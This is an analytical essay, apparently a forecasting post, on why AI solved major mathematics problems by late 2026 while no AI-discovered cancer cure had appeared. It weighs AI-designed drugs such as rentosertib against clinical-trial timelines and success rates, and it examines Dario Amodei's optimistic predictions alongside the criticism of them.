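The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, but this is not a sign that it doubts the proof. Its rules require a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years afterwards and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so no award could be due yet. The harder question is whether somebody whose proof relied so heavily on an AI should receive the money at all. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said "We haven't decided" and that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according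 to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*.

Alpöge and Buckmaster also published a 79-page paper on 20 November in which they claim a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no external force. As of 22 November, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* in Hindustan Times.

### The 722 manuscripts

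On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Only 127 of them come with computer-checkable code, and OpenAI published the model's reasoning for 10, according to figures from The Economist cited in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026).

The mathematician Peter Woit called the release a disorganised mess in *Slopocalypse* (2026) and passed on reports that some of the proofs were wrong. He also noted that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 open problems. If each manuscript answers one problem, the model solved at most 18 percent of them, and the manuscripts with checkable code cover about 3 percent.

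Solving even 3 percent of several thousand open problems would have astonished most people in early 2025. But many open problems are open because few people have tried them, so an unknown share of the 722 would not meet the definition of a breakthrough. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress until mathematicians have sorted through them, which The Economist expects to take years.

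### Laboratory science

There is less evidence of AI discoveries in laboratory science. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a research group in Copenhagen objected, saying it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The group disputes who deserves credit, not whether the enzyme system is real. If the group is right, Claude might have supplied the key idea or added little to what the group already knew.

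The Navier–Stokes dispute raised the same difficulty. Axios, in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), asks whether researchers can still safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If scientists routinely tell a model what they have found so far, forecasters and other outsiders also can't easily separate the model's discoveries from the scientists' own.

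Other findings have clearer experimental support. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses.

Another example concerns cancer. In October 2025 researchers at Google and Yale University reported that their model had picked out an existing experimental drug, silmitasertib. The model predicted that the drug would make certain tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise, but only if a little interferon, an immune signalling protein, was also present. Laboratory tests on human cells matched the prediction. Many treatments that work on cells fail in people, so this is only a promising lead.

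A result in materials science held up less well. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers described MatterGen, a model that proposes new inorganic materials, and presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that a laboratory had made to its design. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in the model's training data. The experiment had worked, but the compound probably wasn't a new discovery.

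These results refute the claim that AI contributes nothing new to biology. But none of them solves a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of specialists have failed to solve.

### Why mathematics came first

Part of the explanation is that checking a proof has become very quick. One of the independent programs accepted the Riemann proof in about 28 minutes and another in about 3. Until recently, turning an argument into Lean took people a long time. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes volunteers working through the prime number theorem in Lean a few hours at a time, at weekends. OpenAI's model formalised its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

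When attempts are easy to check, a system can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt is independent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 1 percent with ten attempts, 63 percent with 1,000, and more than 99 percent with 5,000. A mathematical system can make 5,000 attempts in days. Without a reliable checker, the correct attempt would be hard to pick out from thousands of wrong ones that looked just as convincing.

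In August 2026, Anthropic described how an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. He told it to keep going, and about 60 copies of Claude then worked for a day and a half, running thousands of numerical tests and refereeing each other's arguments. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they did improve on a related result. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2 percent. Testing 650 ideas in biology would have taken years and a great deal of money, because each one would have needed chemicals, cells and someone to look after them.

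A checker also makes long arguments possible, because when it finds a faulty step, the system can repair it and carry on. Medicine has no program that can find the faulty step in a plan to treat cancer.

So success in mathematics is weaker evidence of general ability in an AI system than in a person. A person who proved the Riemann hypothesis would probably be good at many other intellectual tasks, but an AI system might have proved it partly through an amount of trial and error that works only where checking takes almost no time or effort.

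### How much warning the absence gave

Cole Wyeth wrote in February 2025 that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about, and the claim was defensible at the time. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 19 months later, and the Riemann proof followed two and a half months after that. Anyone who had concluded from the earlier absence that important theorems were many years away would have been badly wrong.

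A sceptic who made the same observation in February 2023 and predicted that no AI would solve a Millennium problem in the next 19 months would have been right. The absence of breakthroughs looked much the same on both dates. It was fairly good evidence of what AI could do at the time, but it couldn't show how soon that would change.

Smaller results gave a better warning. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). The disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in a plane, a problem dating from 1946 (Edwards, 2026), followed in May, and Claude's result about the zeros came in August. Paul Christiano's view predicts roughly this pattern, with lesser discoveries before greater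 ones. But the whole sequence, from Knuth's problem to the Riemann hypothesis, took less than nine months.

Even people close to the work did not foresee the proof. In August Anthropic wrote that "We don't expect" Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. This may have been strictly correct, because it concerned only those techniques, and early reviewers of the November proof say that one of its central ideas is to carry methods from a different area, the Weil conjectures, over to the whole numbers. But nobody could have learned from Anthropic's remark that a proof was three months away. Conrey had examined the August paper before Anthropic published it, and in November he told AFP, "I really did not see this coming at all."

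A proof can appear within days of a system becoming able to find it, so the lack of proofs in early 2025 was good evidence about AI's ability at that time. It was still a poor guide to the following two years. The lack of a cure should be a worse guide, because it is weaker evidence even about present ability. A sceptic can fairly reply that mathematics is a selected example, remembered because important results came so suddenly after years without them. It shows that a field can change this quickly, not that most will.

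### How critics have responded

Many mathematicians object that the new proofs explain nothing. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the Riemann proof "doesn't answer it at all" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Eugenia Cheng compared the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering. They have a good case if the purpose of mathematics is human understanding. But the fact that AI found a proof still matters a great deal for forecasting what machines will be able to do.

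The complaint identifies a real weakness. A superintelligence should be able to explain its own proofs, but the papers so far have been very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that OpenAI's paper "is not written for humans". This is decent evidence that superintelligence had not arrived by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about whether it will arrive by 2031, because AI seems unlikely to stop improving before it can write clearly.

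Others dismiss the results as brute force. Sophia Chen of Wired said this of the Navier–Stokes work, as The Week reports in *Proof*. The description is fair for work that used 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models produce). It fits Claude's August result much less well, because that took 31 million tokens, about 4,000 times fewer.

The most important objection for cures is that success in mathematics won't transfer to other fields. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges the sciences on a scale from deductive fields, where reasoning alone settles a question, to inductive ones, where only observation can. On this view, AI succeeded first in pure mathematics, is now succeeding in theoretical computer science, and will have a harder time in fields that depend more on experiments. As an example of failure in physics,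 the essay cites an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

That failure isn't very informative, because the Navier–Stokes effort used about 325 times as many tokens and no program can check a theory of gravity in minutes. The scale itself is more persuasive, and it fits the order of events so far. But it doesn't show whether the cures are missing because of delay or because AI is weak in biology. To find out, somebody would have to compare AI's proposals with those of good biologists in the same experiments. Sixteen working viruses out of about 300 designs can't settle the question, because we don't know how many a skilled human team would have got.

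Fields close to mathematics may give an earlier answer. In early December, American security agencies and a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, after what the agencies described as recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Zvi, in *AI #197*, thought the matter serious but was waiting for the situation to become clearer, and AI's part in it was still uncertain. He also warned against reasoning from any fixed list of what AI will be able to do. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve quickly, so if AI did contribute to the advances, its mathematical ability would already have practical consequences, though in a field that, unlike medicine, doesn't require waiting to see whether patients recover.

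## Working out how long a cancer treatment takes to appear

A new cancer drug typically takes about ten years to go from a designed molecule to an approved medicine. One that first reached pharmacies in December 2026 would usually have been designed around the start of 2017, before the first large language models. Some drugs are approved much faster, so we also need to estimate how quickly a drug from a recent AI model could have been approved.

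### Why there is no single cure to wait for

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply when they should stop. They start in different organs and depend on different mutations, so a drug that works against one often does nothing against another. Oncologists gave The Guardian this reason for not expecting one universal cure, according to Mosregtoday's *Искусственный интеллект против рака*, a Russian summary of the newspaper's article. Doctors already cure most men with testicular cancer and most children with the most common childhood leukaemia, but advanced pancreatic cancer still kills most patients within a year. An AI system could cure one cancer without curing nearly any of the others, so a sceptic who treats the lack of a cure as evidence against near-term superintelligence should specify which cancer they mean.

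Tumours also evolve. A tumour one centimetre across contains very roughly a billion cells, and they differ from each other because cells pick up mutations as they divide. Suppose one cell in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a certain drug. The tumour then holds about 100 resistant cells before treatment begins. Even if the drug kills all the others and no scan can find the tumour, the survivors can grow into a new one that the drug doesn't affect.

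If resistance to a second drug is equally rare and independent of the first, only one cell in 100 trillion resists both, and a tumour of this size probably contains none. Doctors combine drugs for this reason. But the drugs' side effects add up, and a single mutation sometimes protects a cell against several drugs.

Doctors can't tell when a tumour disappears whether they have cured the patient, because a few hidden cells can bring the disease back. They usually judge by whether patients survive five years, although some breast cancers return later than that. A patient first treated in December 2026 cannot show five-year survival before December 2031, the last month that counts as near-term. A trial takes longer because it has to enrol its patients, which took 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).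 At that pace, a trial that opened in December 2026 would treat its last patient in April 2028 and have five-year results for everyone in April 2033.

Regulators don't wait that long. They often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours or delays their growth, and such a drug may extend life by only a few months. An extremely effective drug would also be obvious early. If most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer were still alive after two years, doctors would recognise a major advance without needing five-year figures.

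### The stages and how many drugs survive them

Researchers first need a target, usually a protein that the disease depends on, and a molecule that affects it. They test many versions of the molecule in cells, choose one, and give it to animals to look for dangerous effects. In the United States, the developer then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people.

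Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in a few dozen people. In cancer trials, these are usually patients whose other treatments have failed. Phase 2 trials look for the first signs of benefit in a larger group, and Phase 3 trials compare the drug with existing care in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then reviews the results, which takes about eight months for a new drug given priority review and about a year otherwise.

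*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives an earlier baseline, drawn from more than 21,000 compounds in trials that ran between 2000 and 2015. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* covers 2014 to 2023. *AI in Drug Discovery* gives three to six years as the usual range for the work before Phase 1. The table combines all three sources. Its length for each trial phase is Wong, Siah and Lo's median for a single trial.

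| Stage | Typical length | Success, all drugs, 2000–2015 | Success, cancer, 2000–2015 | Success, all drugs, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 3–6 years | – | – | – |
| Phase 1 | 1.6 years | 66.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 2.9 years | 58.3% | 32.7% | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 3.8 years | 59.0% (with review) | 35.5% (with review) | 55% |
| Review | 8–12 months | – | – | 92% |
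| Phase 1 to approval | – | 13.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

Most of the apparent halving of the overall rate between the two periods comes from differences in counting. If a drug had a Phase 3 trial but no recorded Phase 2 trial, Wong and colleagues assumed that it had passed Phase 2. When they counted as other studies do, without filling in missing trials, their rate was 6.9 percent instead of 13.8 percent. There also seems to be a smaller, real decline. BIO (2021), the American biotechnology trade association, put the rate at 7.9 percent for 2011 to 2020.

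Cancer drugs are less likely than most drugs to be approved. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the full version of the analysis that Norstella summarises, gives them a 4.7 percent chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval.

The 3.4 percent in the table is lower than the 6.7 percent you get by multiplying the three cancer rates above it. The overall figure leaves out drugs that were still in later trials when the data ended, but the earlier phase rates count those drugs as successes. Wong and colleagues also counted every pairing of a drug with a disease, and companies often try one drug against many cancers. Counting only the main disease for each drug raises the overall cancer rate to 11.4 percent.

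At Citeline's rate, a company would need to start Phase 1 trials of about 21 cancer drugs to expect one approval. If AI systems had designed 20 such drugs, each with an independent 4.7 percent chance of approval, there would be a 38 percent chance that none of them ever reached patients. Even a long wait could therefore produce no approved drug, even if the AI were no worse than human chemists.

Estimates of the total length of cancer trials differ by almost a factor of two. Wong and colleagues found a median of 13.1 years in clinical trials, against 5.9 to 7.2 years for other diseases. *Breast cancer drugs* reports a median of 7.8 years for breast cancer drugs and 6.9 years for other cancer drugs, measured from the application to start trials to FDA approval. In China the median was 6.4 years for cancer drugs approved from 2020 to 2024, according to *Clinical Benefit, Price, and Regulatory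 Approval of Cancer Drugs*.

The gap is probably due in part to Wong and colleagues adding together the lengths of separate trials, since a cancer trial may keep following patients after the regulator approves the drug. The shorter estimates are based only on approved drugs, and are more useful here because the question is how soon a drug that works could have arrived.

The industry as a whole shows no sign yet of getting faster. Applied Clinical Trials reports that clinical development across all diseases took 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. Some of the increase was idle time between trials, which grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

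### A molecule designed in March 2024

Suppose an AI model designed a molecule against a known cancer target in March 2024, and the molecule works. Laboratory and animal work would take three years, the short end of the usual range because the target is already known, so the first patient would receive the molecule in March 2027. Approval would take another 6.9 years, until about February 2034.

A faster schedule is possible. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes a drug, rentosertib, that took about 18 months to go from the choice of a target to an optimised molecule, compared with the typical four to five years. If all the work before Phase 1 took 18 months, the first patient would be treated in September 2025. This is optimistic, because rentosertib's 18 months did not include safety tests in animals.

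The FDA can also grant accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. For drugs that took this route, a median of 4.9 years passed between the application to start trials and the application for approval, according to *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times*. With eight months added for priority review, the FDA would approve the molecule in about April 2031.

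On a slow schedule of six years in the laboratory and 13.1 years in trials (Wong and colleagues' figure), approval would come in 2043 at the earliest.

All these dates apply only if AI does nothing to speed up the trials and the treatment succeeds, which most treatments do not. The typical date, early 2034, is more than seven years after December 2026, and even the fast date is more than four years after it.

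### The fastest cases

A median doesn't show how quickly an exceptional drug can reach approval, and we might expect a near-superintelligent system to design exceptional drugs. The best-known exceptional drug is imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia. It went from its first patient in June 1998 to FDA approval in May 2001, a little under three years.

The disease depends on a single abnormal protein, which forms when two chromosomes exchange pieces, and imatinib blocks that protein. Doctors could see the effect in ordinary blood tests within weeks. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 early-stage patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The FDA reviewed the drug in under three months and approved it on evidence of this kind, without waiting for a Phase 3 trial to finish.

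The research behind imatinib took much longer. Scientists identified the abnormal chromosome in 1960, and chemists had made the molecule by the early 1990s, years before any patient took it. Imatinib is also not a cure for everyone. Most patients who respond can expect to live about as long as other people, but many have to keep taking the pill, and some develop resistant cells.

Its speed was unusual but not unique. Adagrasib, a drug for lung cancers with one particular mutation, took 2.9 years from its first trial to the application for approval, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. The median for the drugs in that analysis, all for rare conditions, was 7.2 years.

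The first COVID-19 vaccines were developed even faster. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The United States authorised it nine days later.

Researchers had spent years studying related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines before Covid-19 appeared. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies overlapped trial phases they normally run one after another. Covid-19 was also so common that results came quickly. Pfizer's main trial enrolled more than 43,000 people and reached its final result after only 170 of them had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

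A cancer trial can have the same funding and overlapping phases, but it will produce results as quickly only if the drug, like imatinib, has a dramatic effect that doctors can measure straight away. In both examples, researchers also started from a well-understood target, which most cancers lack.

If the molecule from March 2024 needed 18 months of laboratory work and, like imatinib, three years of trials, it would reach approval in about August 2028. At the pace of the COVID-19 vaccines, it would have been approved in February 2025. A 2024 model could therefore in principle have led to an approved cancer drug by December 2026, but this would have required a pace that the industry has reached only for vaccines, during a pandemic, with governments carrying much of the financial risk.

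### AI-discovered drugs in 2026

Here, an AI-discovered drug means a medicine whose target or molecule was mainly found or designed by AI. Most studies use a looser definition. The usual starting point is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that the 75 included vaccines and existing drugs for which AI had found a new use. About half the trials were in cancer. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 67 of the 75 were still in trials at the end of 2023, mostly in Phases 1 and 2.

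Of the 24 compounds that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, or about 87 percent, compared with an industry rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is roughly the usual rate. With only ten results, the data are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

One explanation is that Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI has become good at designing well-behaved molecules but hasn't yet made it easier to know which targets matter.

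Even the Phase 1 advantage may have little to do with AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports Bender and colleagues' objection that most of these programmes chose familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Newer data show a similar but smaller advantage. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares small companies that used AI with similar companies that didn't. Over the most recent three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes got through Phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group, and about the usual share got through Phase 2. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse. Roland counts programmes in which AI designed the molecule, found the target or only chose which disease to treat, so this group too includes more than strictly AI-discovered drugs.

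Several drugs developed with AI have failed. Recursion's REC-994, for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, showed limited benefit in trials. *AI in Drug Discovery* recounts that Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's results suggested that drugs of the same kind had little effect, and that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug did not work. Delay can't explain these cases, because the drugs or similar ones were tested in patients. But 72 percent of all drugs fail Phase 2, so a few failures don't show that drugs developed with AI are worse than others.

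Rentosertib is the drug that can most plausibly be called AI-discovered. Insilico Medicine's software identified a protein, TNIK, as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then designed a molecule to block it. In an early Phase 2 trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in those taking 60 milligrams a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, so the effect could easily be smaller in a larger trial.

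Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in that larger trial, which is Phase 3. The company plans to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030. Rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2021, so it would by then have spent eight or nine years in trials and review. AI may have saved about three years in the laboratory, but the time needed for trials and review looks ordinary.

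Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. Takeda, which owns it, says about 70 percent of patients in its Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a separate trial it cleared the skin completely in more than 35 percent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill. The FDA has accepted the application for priority review and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

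If the FDA approves zasocitinib, people will disagree about whether it is the first AI-discovered medicine. BioSpace describes it as "designed with AI", but AI did not find its target, TYK2, a protein that the drug Sotyktu also blocks. Nimbus Therapeutics, which created the molecule, relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind, alongside machine learning. Whether zasocitinib meets the strict definition depends on how much each method contributed to the design.

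Regulators have already approved one medicine for a use identified with AI. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used their system to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA authorised it for emergency use that November and fully approved it for some hospital patients in 2022. Jayatunga and colleagues' broad approach, which includes new uses for old drugs, could include this case. Their strict definition excludes it because people had already discovered both the molecule and its target.

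With that exception, no AI-discovered drug has been approved. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, says that after 13 years of AI in drug development no drug has gone from AI discovery to full approval and wide use, according to Mosregtoday. She is right on the strict definition. But 13 years has not been long enough for a fair test of the technology, because only 75 compounds had reached trials by the end of 2023. At the industry's usual rate of 6.7 percent, about five of them would eventually be approved, and most had not been in trials long enough for that to happen.

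### Watson for Oncology

Delay explains missing cures so well that people could also use it to excuse a system that doesn't work, and IBM's Watson is a reason to be wary of this. In 2012 IBM announced that Watson, a computer system that had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would revolutionise cancer treatment. It was supposed to recommend treatments by combining the thousands of oncology studies published every year with patient data and expert advice. Gorski (2017), in *IBM's Watson versus cancer*, summed up the result as hype crashing into reality, after the health news site STAT reported in September 2017 that the product had fallen far short of what IBM promised.

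Watson for Oncology recommended existing treatments, so the time it takes to put a new drug through trials doesn't explain its failure. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained it largely on invented patients, and its advice reflected their preferences more than what it had learned from the literature. Doctors in other countries complained that its recommendations didn't suit their patients. MD Anderson, a hospital in Texas, spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat anyone.

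More time would not have fixed these faults, and hospitals could find them by comparing the system's advice with their own specialists' judgment. Watson's technology has little in common with today's language models, so its failure is poor evidence about their abilities. But it does show that only some medical promises take years to test. Outsiders may need a decade to check a company's claim that its AI will design new drugs, but only months to check a claim that it can choose the best existing treatment.

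### Judging the models of 2024, 2025 and 2026

A molecule designed by an early-2024 model would have been in its first trial by December 2026 only if its developers had moved unusually fast. On the typical schedule, its first patient would have been a few months away. A molecule designed in March 2025 would have finished laboratory work in September 2026 at the earliest, and one designed by a 2026 model might have shown promise in cells. The systems that produced the year's famous proofs were even newer, and no cancer drug they designed could have gone through trials by the end of the year.

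The lack of an approved cure is therefore almost no evidence about any of these models. Even if the 2024 models had been brilliant at designing cancer drugs, pharmacies would have had none of those drugs in December 2026 unless they had been developed as fast as the pandemic vaccines. The absence is better evidence about the AI of 2017, which nobody thinks was close to superintelligence. The good results for rentosertib and zasocitinib can't show how well a current model designs medicines either, because AI systems from before 2022 designed both drugs.

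New uses for old drugs are a better test of recent models, because doctors already know how safe those drugs are. A repurposed drug can reach approval in about 6.5 years, compared with 13 to 15 for a new cancer drug, according to *Advances and Challenges in Drug Screening for Cancer Therapy*. Baricitinib went from suggestion to emergency use in nine months, though again in a pandemic. Noticing that a common pill works against a particular tumour would be close to what Dwarkesh Patel asked for in 2023, and Google and Yale's silmitasertib finding was only a small step towards that. The lack of a striking repurposing success counts somewhat more against the models of 2024 and 2025 than the lack of a new drug, though researchers would still have had to test the idea in patients.

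For new molecules, Phase 2 trials should provide the first informative results about the 2024 models. AI has so far shown no advantage in that phase. Using Wong and colleagues' median trial lengths, a molecule designed in March 2024 would finish Phase 2 in about March 2030 on the fast schedule and September 2031 on the typical one. If many such molecules had finished Phase 2 by then and failed at the industry's usual rate, slow trials would no longer be a good explanation for the lack of breakthroughs from the models that designed them.

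## Estimating how much of that time intelligence could save

Researchers developing a medicine spend part of their time thinking, which a more capable AI system could do faster. They spend the rest growing cells, treating patients and waiting for results. How quickly superintelligence could produce cures depends on how long the rest takes and whether better thinking would shorten it.

### Amodei's case for fast progress

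Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Such a system would be close to superintelligence. He then asks what biology could achieve in the 5 to 10 years after it arrives.

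Amodei doesn't expect intelligence to solve everything within days, because five things would limit it. Physical processes take time, because cells need days to grow and scientists often can't design one experiment until they have seen the result of another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even enormous computing power would allow predictions only slightly further ahead. Laws and social habits restrict what people may do. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics. He therefore accepts that a cure for cancer may take some minimum time to develop, however much intelligence is available.

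He still expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of its progress. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method, and that these account for more than half of all progress. His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Scientists had known about that part of bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also observes that the same few researchers make such discoveries repeatedly, often on small budgets, which suggests that skill matters more than money or luck. Since many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, millions of AI copies could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that 50 to 100 years of progress could fit into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that 100 years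 could fit into one, because some experiments would still have to follow others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s nobody could have known which of many bacterial oddities was worth pursuing, even though in hindsight the idea was available for decades. Researchers worked out that this one was an immune system by comparing its DNA with viral DNA, very little of which they had sequenced in the 1980s. So they spent some of the 25 years collecting data, and the need for data is one of the limits Amodei himself lists.

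His argument about clinical trials is better. He says trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. A drug with a dramatic effect needs a much smaller trial, and regulators approve it more readily. Amodei thinks the whole process could take about a year for such a drug and cites the COVID-19 vaccines. But imatinib had a dramatic effect and still took almost three years to get from its first patient to approval.

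He also predicts that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95 percent or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, which he says puts people on course to eliminate most cancer this century anyway. At that rate, death rates would fall by about 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, and a 95 percent fall would take nearly 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than compress a century of progress at the current rate, although a few major discoveries could speed up the decline.

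Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, when it could become radically smarter. Amodei argues in a footnote that AI probably will improve itself, but that each increase in intelligence will achieve less as other limits begin to matter more. His forecast therefore depends more on how far those limits can be overcome than on how intelligent AI becomes.

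### The promise to investors

In a video for prospective investors that Anthropic released on 10 November 2026, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer*).

This goes further than the essay, where the 5 to 10 years began only once powerful AI existed and Amodei left its arrival date open. A promise for "less than a decade" sets a deadline of November 2036. To meet it, powerful AI has to arrive by November 2031 at the latest if biology then needs five years, and already had to exist when he spoke if biology needs ten. Amodei also allowed in the essay that some rare and difficult cancers might persist, which is hard to reconcile with calling cancer a relic.

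Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing all these diseases within ten years was impossible. According to Guzmán's *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción*, he agreed that AI could help to treat them, but wondered whether people like Amodei knew very little about medicine or were deliberately misleading the public. "Impossible" is a little too strong, because a few drugs have gone through trials in three years. But cancer is more than a hundred different diseases, so nearly eliminating it would take many such drugs, and doctors would then have to treat almost everyone who needed them.

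David Ricks of Eli Lilly wrote that a cure on this schedule "would be amazing" but was not likely. He called the map of biology "largely a blank page" and said proof from randomised trials in people was the slowest step. Kalinic also reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that the biotech executive Rami Elghandour thought these were "insane things to say in an IPO pitch". Amodei had written in August that the promise to cure cancer was "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people found it deceptive.

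Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, used the phrase "complete BS" when recalling a conversation with a tech leader who had claimed that AI would cure 90 percent of human disease in seven years, according to Mint. Several reports quote the phrase as his view of such timelines. As evidence, Leiden said that Vertex had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 drug compounds and that none of them produced a working drug, according to Rawat in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*. If the candidates failed in the laboratory, slow trials explain this result less well than they explain the lack of a cure. But Leiden didn't say when the companies tried, which systems they used or whether human chemists had found anything in the same data, which may not have contained a working drug.

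Both sides have something to gain. Amodei was selling shares, and drug executives worry that AI companies will become their competitors, as The Business Times reports in *AI’s billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. The most useful reply therefore comes from Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board. In an interview with the Financial Times, summarised by the Israeli news site Ynet, he rejected the idea of curing cancer and Alzheimer's within five to ten years. He said AI can predict code and language much better than it can predict the human body, because scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the body and a much larger share of how code and language work.

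Narasimhan said AI already cuts up to two years from Novartis's early search for molecules, which normally takes four. He expects it to shorten the whole process from 12 years to 8 within a decade. He also hopes the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials will rise from 8 percent to 12 percent. These would be large improvements for a drug company, but far short of Amodei's "age of miracles".

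### Why thinking may not be enough

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he imagines people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. He argues that even the most intelligent reader couldn't work out how a body ages from every published paper, because the necessary experiments haven't been done. Those experiments take months or years, since AI can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider.

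Kelly expects AI to accelerate science. He and Amodei both think experiments set a minimum time, but they disagree about how long it is. Kelly gives no figure, which makes his view hard to test. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a later version of the essay, he adds that science also depends on imagination and persistence. Persistence now looks like a poor example of something AI lacks, since Claude kept working on the Riemann hypothesis after its first 650 ideas had failed.

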